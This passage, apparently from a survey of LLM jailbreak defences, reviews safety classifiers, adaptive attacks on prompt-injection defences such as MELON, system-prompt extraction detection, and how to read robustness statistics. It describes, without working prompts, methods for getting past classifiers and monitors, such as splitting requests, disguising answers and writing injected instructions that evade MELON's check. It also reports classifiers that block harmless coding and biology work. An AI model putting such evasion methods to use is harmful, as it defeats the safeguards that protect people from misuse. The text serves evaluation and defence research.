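2. Repeat the measurement at each step of the answer and compare it with the value for the prompt.
3. If attention stays unusually spread out, weaken or even reverse the change that one layer makes to the model's internal state.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of attacks blocked across seven kinds of jailbreak rose from 38.1% to 97.0%, while the refusal rate on two sets of harmless prompts fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B also improved on both measures. Without the step that compares each answer with its own prompt, Llama still blocked 93.7% of attacks but refused 77.8% of the harmless prompts.

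With the defence, some models blocked more attacks but also refused more harmless requests. On Gemma 3 4B, the share of attacks blocked rose from 42.7% to 63.3%, and over-refusal rose from 8.7% to 11.7%. On Qwen 3 14B, the share blocked rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, and over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, and attacks spread over several conversation turns, to future work.

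## 2024 to 2026: patching deployed models with safety classifiers

No defence has stopped every jailbreak, so some developers do not rely on the model alone to resist attacks. They add safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, and they patch the classifiers when someone finds a way past them.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argued for repairing defences quickly because fixed ones kept failing. For example, attackers had publicly broken a defence called circuit breakers within hours of its release. In 2025, Anthropic announced a similar plan to keep its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company would make jailbreaks harder, detect those that succeeded and keep improving its defences.

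Several layers of defence are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten if the same attacks fool all three. Repairs also have to come before serious harm does. Peng and colleagues point out that this is more likely when misuse takes many exchanges with the model than when a single answer can do great damage.

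### Training a filter on variations of one jailbreak

The best method that Peng and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. Collect one or a few successful jailbreaks of each kind.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 variations on each kind, in the same style but with different harmful requests.
3. Train an input filter on these variations and on ordinary harmless requests.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that it blocks no more ordinary requests than before.

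The team tried this on three language models with six kinds of jailbreak. After the filter had trained on variations of a single example of each kind, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often on average, and altered versions of those attacks succeeded 93.6% less often. An attack that used to work half the time would then work 0.2% of the time, or 3.2% of the time in its altered form.

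Peng and colleagues call the altered versions "out-of-distribution", but each belonged to one of the six attack families used in training. For jailbreaks written in code, for instance, the training examples used two encodings and the altered version used Morse code. The experiment shows that a filter can learn a family from one example, but it did not test whether the filter can stop a new family.

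Most of the benefit came from the variations. Averaged over original and altered versions, attacks succeeded 12% of the time without them and about 1.3% with them. Another method had a language model write text-matching rules to catch the jailbreaks. It also did well against the original kinds of attack but lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered versions.

The filter blocked few additional harmless requests, but the researchers acknowledge that this is partly because the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same collection. They also warn that attackers who know how the repairs work may be able to design jailbreaks around them.

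### Classifiers trained from written rules

Rapid response has to wait for an attack. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started instead from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. The team at Anthropic turned the rules into training data in several steps:

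1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs translated and reworded this text or combined it with known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model invented further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
4. The team added a large pool of ordinary harmless text and trained two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers.

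The answer classifier updates its score with every token and can stop an answer partway through. The rules for allowed content serve the same purpose as the harmless look-alikes in refusal training.

The paper's two main results come from different systems:

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the rules | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
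| Test | More than 3,000 hours of attacks by people | Automated attacks, using techniques kept out of training |
| Result | No jailbreak answered all ten test questions | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Harmless requests | Refused about 44% of all traffic | Refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model |

The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was unusable as a product. The improved version was practical, although it had not faced the same attackers, and it raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, with a larger increase for chemistry questions. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject, the system wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic.

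In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part, and four teams got answers to all eight test questions. One team used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly every question in a subject. Another used a nearly universal one, and the other two combined several jailbreaks.

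Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable help with most of them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection matters most where a single answer is enough to cause harm. The two teams that combined jailbreaks showed that an attacker may not need a universal one.

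### A cheaper system that reads both sides

Attackers had found two general ways around the first system. They split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. Such tricks can make the model less useful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam fell from 74.2% to 49% with one trick and 32.3% with another. The large gap between the two suggests that an attacker could find a trick that lowers performance less.

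Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its request. To reduce the cost, they then added a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the signals already present inside the language model. The final system works in two stages:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange too. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
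3. The system combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is too high:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Of 100,000 requests, about 5,500 would get the second check and 50 would be refused. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one leads only to another check. The probe also adds a different kind of evidence, since its scores and the separate classifier's agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did.

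The next table compares the designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that answered more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
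| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with the probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are clear, and Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The evidence that this system is also the most robust is weaker. It had one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which is hard to distinguish from the roughly two expected at the single classifier's rate. Anthropic also reports a drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in the final system, but most of that drop seems to have come from other changes, since the first design in this table already refused only 0.073%.

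The paid testers found no universal jailbreak in either two-stage system. Experts outside that programme did find some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A testing programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with broader classifiers than its earlier models had. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier triggered, the system informed the user and passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

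Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers too strict because it wanted to release the model soon, and narrower classifiers would have taken longer to develop. An Anthropic employee told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first.

Anthropic calls the extra strictness a safety margin. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 for clearly safe to 1 for clearly harmful, and 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful:

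| Block requests scoring above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 5,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 stops four more harmful requests and blocks 4,000 more harmless ones. It also protects against some jailbreaks. If a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 0.7 to 0.4, the request gets past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.2. The same disguise could lower a borderline request's score from 0.45 to 0.15 and get it past the stricter threshold, but such a request is unlikely to do much harm. A disguise that lowered the harmful request's score to 0.1 would get it past both thresholds.

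Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also need to do. They allow many low-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, but block a large share as a safety margin. They also block some ordinary coding and debugging by mistake.

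Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic acknowledged this within days. The founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research without telling users when the limits applied. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company reversed this policy after researchers and developers accused it of sabotage. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards, so they must be robust, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It apologized and made the limits visible.

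### A reported jailbreak and a suspension

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not explain the security concern in detail.

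Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic also tested other models, including some from competitors. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had entered the safety margin but had not unlocked any of Fable 5's special abilities.

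Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test, while a paid contest of more than 1,000 hours produced none. After the suspension, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but its account includes no test scores from the center.

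### What the 99% figure measures

The figure is good evidence that Anthropic repaired the reported weakness. But it covers only one technique, which the developers knew about when they trained the classifier, so it does not measure resistance to jailbreaks in general. Peng and colleagues' filter had cut known attacks by 99.6%, but altered versions of them by only 93.6%. Anthropic did not publish a comparable figure for altered versions of the Amazon technique or for unrelated jailbreaks. Attacks designed against a particular filter are an even harder test.

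A small failure rate can also add up. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The danger may be smaller in this case. Anthropic says the answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect someone who kept trying.

The figure also doesn't show how much safety the repair added. If weaker models could already do what the technique unlocked, blocking it took little away from attackers. Anthropic gave no number for the extra false alarms, so outsiders cannot weigh the benefit against the burden on programmers.

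### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The suspension also exposed a disagreement about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

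- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the scores determines a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

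Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the rating would have been high. Today it would be 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A rating can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if nobody repairs the jailbreak. This is reasonable for a measure of added danger, but it makes a low rating weak evidence of how well a safeguard works. Judging from Anthropic's comparison with other models, the Amazon technique would have scored low on capability gain, although it had got past the classifiers.

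### Narrowing the classifiers again

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that harmful and useful research can look alike. For instance, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

On August 7, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help with biology lessons. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional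 biology research and drug development.

Retraining the classifier can let more harmless requests through while still blocking dangerous ones. In the invented example, it could lower the score of a question about a blood test from 0.3 to 0.05 while leaving a dangerous request at 0.7. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 would instead let through every request that scored between those values, whether harmless or harmful. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish a comparison of how well the old and new classifiers resisted jailbreaks. The large reduction was easier to achieve because the original filter had blocked nearly everything.

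Claude Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable. The classifiers still caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they triggered more often than Claude Opus 5's. Axios reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. It also began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities, a task close to the one that had led to the suspension in June.

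## 2020 to 2026: telling general robustness from a fit to known attacks

In more than 99% of cases, Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique that Amazon had reported, but the developers knew the technique when they trained the classifier. To find out whether a defence works more generally, testers need attacks that its developers did not prepare for. Athalye and colleagues set a strict standard for this in 2018. They define an attack as adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is complete, fully knows how the defence works, and stays within the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the attacker starts again from the new version.

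They also recommended combining the results of different attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 10 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 10. Scoring each attack separately gives 90% accuracy both times, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 20 images, so robust accuracy is at most 80%.

### Image defences that had already passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new image defences came with some kind of adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, and found that most added no robustness.

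Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had given the attack the wrong goal. Suppose an attack has to change a classifier's answer and also avoid a detector, and the tester searches for the image with the highest total score on the two tasks. Even a perfect search would pick an image that scores 10 on the first task and −3 on the second over one that scores 2 on both, because its total is 7 rather than 4. Only the image that scores 2 on both succeeds at both tasks.

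The team's attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. The team found that many defences combining a new method with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to find the model's errors. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and the team concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

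Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated as much of the work as they could. Their AutoAttack, which the *RobustBench* leaderboard uses, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with large steps, and at set points they check how many steps since the last check raised the loss. If fewer than three quarters did, they halve the step size and return to the best image found so far. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so it can still work when a defence masks the gradients.

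One of the PGD versions also has a new loss, because the usual one can fail on a very confident network. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct. These scores correspond to a probability of about 88% for the correct class. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 1,000, the network makes exactly the same decisions, but the computed probability rounds to 1 and the gradient to 0. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divide one difference between scores by another:

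$$L = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4 both before and after the multiplication, so the developer cannot hide the gradient this way.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 classifiers. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, to be followed by adaptive attacks.

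Later researchers also tried to automate the work of adapting an attack to each defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that broke 75% of a set of exercise-style defences but only 13% of real ones. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real defences. Language models have improved greatly since early 2025, so agents can now do at least this well.

### Unforeseen attacks and new data

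AutoAttack searches thoroughly within one threat model, but real attackers need not stay within it. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced ImageNet-UA, a test with four new kinds of attack that developers had not trained against. The defences of the time gave little protection against these attacks, and the usual ℓ∞ test was a narrow measure of robustness.

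A larger comparison found that standard tests could still help developers choose between models. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 706 hardened image classifiers on 23 kinds of changed data and against six kinds of unforeseen attack. On changed data, robustness fell by an average of 18% for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 31% for those trained against ℓ2 attacks and 24% for ImageNet models. But models that were more robust on the standard test were usually more robust on the changed data too, in an almost linear relationship.

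So a standard score can rank models well and still overstate how robust they will be in use. The ranking also depends on which models are compared. *OODRobustBench* covers well-trained robust classifiers, and a network that has only learned to resist one attack might be far less robust in use than its score suggests.

### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to weaker tests. They reused fixed lists of old jailbreaks or ran general-purpose attack programs without adapting them to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested twelve published defences with attackers that could adapt. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

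The team used four kinds of attacker. Each proposed an attack, looked at how well it worked, kept the most promising attempts and revised them:

- The gradient attacker used the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that had five tries per session and received a score after each. The team updated its weights as it learned from many sessions.
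- The search attacker kept a collection of promising attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write variations on them. It could query the defended system up to 800 times.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows one automated result for each defence. For the search attacker, the protected model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the case of Meta SecAlign, which is a hardened version of Llama 3.3 70B:

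| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted parts of the prompt | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful output | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
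| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
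| MELON | Runs each task twice and compares the actions | Search | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the team used a different test for some of them. The search results come from AgentDojo, a test in which a language model uses tools such as email and a calendar while reading material that may contain injected instructions.

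The results for the three trained defences are the most relevant to hardening. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attacker succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit breakers had made optimised strings much less successful in earlier tests, but they failed every time against the reinforcement-learning attacker. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with those of the image classifiers that had trained on weak or precomputed attacks. In their view, only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

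A fixed attack can be too weak to show whether a defence works. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so any defence added to that model would have appeared perfect. The search attacker succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. Spotlighting lowered that to 47%, although it hardly helped on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker get past it. MELON, for example, runs the user's task normally, then runs it again with a harmless request to summarize the material. If both runs lead to the same action, such as sending an email, MELON flags the action as coming from injected instructions. The search attacker succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without a description of MELON. When the team gave it one, it learned to write instructions that took effect only in the normal run, and its success rate rose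 to 95%.

### What the re-test leaves open

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. A defence that forced attackers to use ten times as much computing power would still count as broken. In the AgentDojo tests, though, the search attacker was often quick, typically needing between 13 and 110 queries on the tasks where it succeeded, depending on the defence and the model.

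Some of the automated attackers also had information an outsider might lack. For example, the search attacker received the detectors' confidence scores. A company that hides these scores and suspends accounts after repeated failures would be harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, since these stop unsophisticated attackers.

The team ran the search only once for each AgentDojo task. Because the search's results varied a lot between runs, more runs would probably have raised the success rates. Automated scoring, however, could overstate an attack's success. One attacker learned to get high scores just by repeating a phrase many times, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

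They also left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted material. Injected instructions cannot change a plan that is already complete, so these attacks would have failed against such systems on most of the chosen tasks. The results therefore do not apply to every possible defence, though these systems cannot do tasks in which the next step depends on what the model reads.

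### People compared with automated attacks

The human attackers and the search attacker both tried 29 of the AgentDojo scenarios, each of which paired a task with a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

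An earlier study had found a wider gap. In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack hardened versions of Llama 3 8B. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per harmful request and could hold a conversation of several turns. If the first attempt only partly succeeded, a second tester started afresh. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes. These are the results on 240 requests:

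| Defence | Best of six automated attacks | Any of the six | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa, a form of refusal training | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Successful human attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes. The automated attacks had only one turn, so the study cannot separate the benefit of human skill from that of a longer conversation.

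The study also found that automated tests could rank defenses in the wrong order. Cygnet, a closed system, had resisted every automated attack in its developers' tests, which made it look stronger than circuit breakers. But human attackers succeeded against it 70.4% of the time, compared with 51.7% against circuit breakers.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on a defence and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. A common way to judge the result is to find the value of p at which such a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

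$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

Even after 100 failures, the true success rate could be close to 3%. For larger tests, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. A tester who wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

An attacker can also keep trying. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

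$$1-(1-p)^{n}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63%. At 3% per attempt, it is about 95%. So a defence could block all 100 attempts in a test and still be likely to fail against an attacker who makes 100 more.

In one such case from the human competition, MELON cut the success rate of submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. At the lower rate, 500 independent attempts would still have about an 87% chance of at least one success.

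Real attempts are rarely independent. People learn from failures, so their chance of success rises over time, while some requests may be so well protected that repeating them never works. The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test, so a hundred failed role-play jailbreaks put no upper limit on the success rate of translated requests.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), a benchmark presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, measured how attack success rates change when the attacker can keep trying. A language model attacked other models in 21 scenarios and could change its approach after seeing each response. The defending models treated every round as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round, but 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds.

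Repetition alone could account for much of this increase. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 15 rounds would succeed 14% of the time. To show that the attacker benefited from adapting, a tester would need to compare it with an attacker that makes 15 attempts without seeing the responses.

The benchmark's results also depended on the attacker and the scenario. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. Each scenario had few trials, so the rates for that scenario are uncertain, but the gap is large enough that an overall average would hide a real difference.

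### An invented defence

Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse three kinds of jailbreak: role-play, translated requests and optimised strings. Testers then compare the model before and after training. All the figures are invented:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the three known kinds of jailbreak, 100 attempts | 60% | 0% |
| Success of encoded requests, a kind kept out of training | 50% | 4% |
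| Success of an adaptive attack, 100 queries per request | 75% | 8% |
| Success of the same attack, 10,000 queries per request | 97% | 64% |
| Success of an undisclosed set of jailbreaks | 40% | 22% |
| Harmless requests in jailbreak form refused | 6% | 45% |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 70% | 61% |

The 0% in the first row shows that the training worked against the attacks it targeted, although the true rate could still be near 3%. It doesn't show how well the model resists other attacks.

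### Attacks kept out of training

The drop from 50% to 4% on encoded requests is better evidence of general robustness, because the model never trained on them. This evidence is weaker the more the held-out attack has in common with the training attacks. Encoded requests, translated requests and optimised strings all look unlike ordinary English. The model may have learned to refuse unusual-looking text, in which case it could still answer a harmful request written in plain, past-tense English.

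A real detector with a nearly perfect score on held-out attacks has this problem. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built AdvGuard to stop users from extracting an application's confidential instructions. It works as follows:

1. A first classifier checks each query separately and blocks obvious attempts.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough.
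3. When a linked group reaches 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high.
4. If it is, a small neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether to block the session.

The team trained the network on three of four families of attack, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each family had been held out. On average, the network detected 99.98% of the held-out attacks and raised no false alarms.

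But AdvGuard is designed for attacks that send many similar queries, and the attacks in all four families sent enough to be detected. Holding out one family changed the attack but kept the similar queries that the detector depends on. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions, or queries in very different styles, may escape detection. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts, which their threat model excludes. The first classifier alone caught only 69% of attacks mixed with ordinary conversations.

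The team also tested AdvGuard against two attacks that revise their queries after each response. These attacks recovered the exact instructions at most 1% of the time, which is good evidence that AdvGuard can stop existing adaptive methods. However, the team did not report redesigning either attack to avoid sending similar queries, which would be the more important test because it would remove that clue.

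For the invented defence, the testers should likewise choose a held-out attack that lacks the features the training attacks share. Past-tense requests in ordinary English would be better than encoded requests.

### Adaptive attacks with larger budgets

In the invented results, the adaptive attack succeeds 8% of the time with 100 queries and 64% with 10,000. A report that gave only the first figure would make the defence look strong. The training has made attacks take more queries, but an attacker who can make 10,000 will usually succeed. Whether this is good enough depends on who is likely to attack and whether the developer can detect thousands of attempts.

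*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reported how much computing attacks needed as well as how often they succeeded. Attacks on JBShield, a jailbreak detector, had a reported success rate of 0% in some settings. JBShield blocks a prompt only if the model's internal state shows signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. Derya and Sunar designed an attack that suppressed the signs of harmful content, and it succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. They then built a replacement that checks several layers of the model. Their strongest attack on the replacement succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing.

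The replacement is a clear improvement under this test. But its designers also designed the attack, and JBShield's developers had also reported good results against an attack adapted to their own defence. Other attacks may succeed where one adaptive attack failed, so the evidence is more convincing when outsiders with a larger budget have also failed to break the defence.

### Attacks that the developer has not seen

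Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, but this is harder when the test set is undisclosed. Against the invented defence, attacks from an undisclosed set succeed 22% of the time, compared with 4% for the encoded requests the developer chose to hold out, so that choice had made the model look more robust than it was.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) keep the jailbreaks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* secret, partly for this reason and partly to avoid spreading them. In October 2026, they reported results for eight models with downloadable weights. Each model received 264 harmful requests, both in plain form and as various jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks. For the three smaller models, it rose by about 21 percentage points.

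Secrecy prevents a developer from training a model on the exact prompts, but the jailbreaks use known techniques from published research and other sources. A model trained on these techniques can therefore do well without being able to resist new ones. The test also covers only single prompts, not longer conversations or tool use.

Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The models may have been genuinely robust, or they may not have understood the disguised requests. The automated judges may have made mistakes. The models may also have recognized the form of a jailbreak and refused it regardless of the request it contained.

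### Harmless requests in the same form

Testers can check the last possibility by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak forms. The invented model refuses 45% of these, up from 6% before training, so at least part of its protection probably comes from reacting to the form.

To measure how large that part is, the developer could train the model to answer harmless requests in jailbreak form until it again refuses only 6% of them, then repeat the attacks. If encoded harmful requests still succeed only 4% of the time, the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones in that form. If they succeed 40% of the time, most of the earlier protection came from refusing encoded text in general.

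The harmless requests also have to resemble real use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used a curated collection of instructions to set the threshold of a jailbreak detector, MTK, so that it should flag 5% of harmless requests. With Llama 2 as the protected model, MTK then flagged 23.6% of the harmless requests in one collection of real user prompts and 20.0% in another. Setting the threshold on real prompts reduced the false alarms but also revealed that the detectors missed many attacks from particular families.

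Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the reference examples that detectors use for comparison. Adding examples that resembled one family of attack could improve detection of that family but worsen detection of others. This is a direct case of narrowing, and an average over all attacks can hide it, so testers should report results for each family separately.

### Whether the model can still do its job

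The invented model's exam score fell from 70% to 61%, which could mean that it lost knowledge or refused some questions. Suppose the exam has 1,000 questions. The original model answered all of them and got 700 right. The hardened model refused 120 and got 610 of the other 880 right, or 69%. In that case, nearly all of the loss comes from refusals, and training on more harmless examples might repair it.

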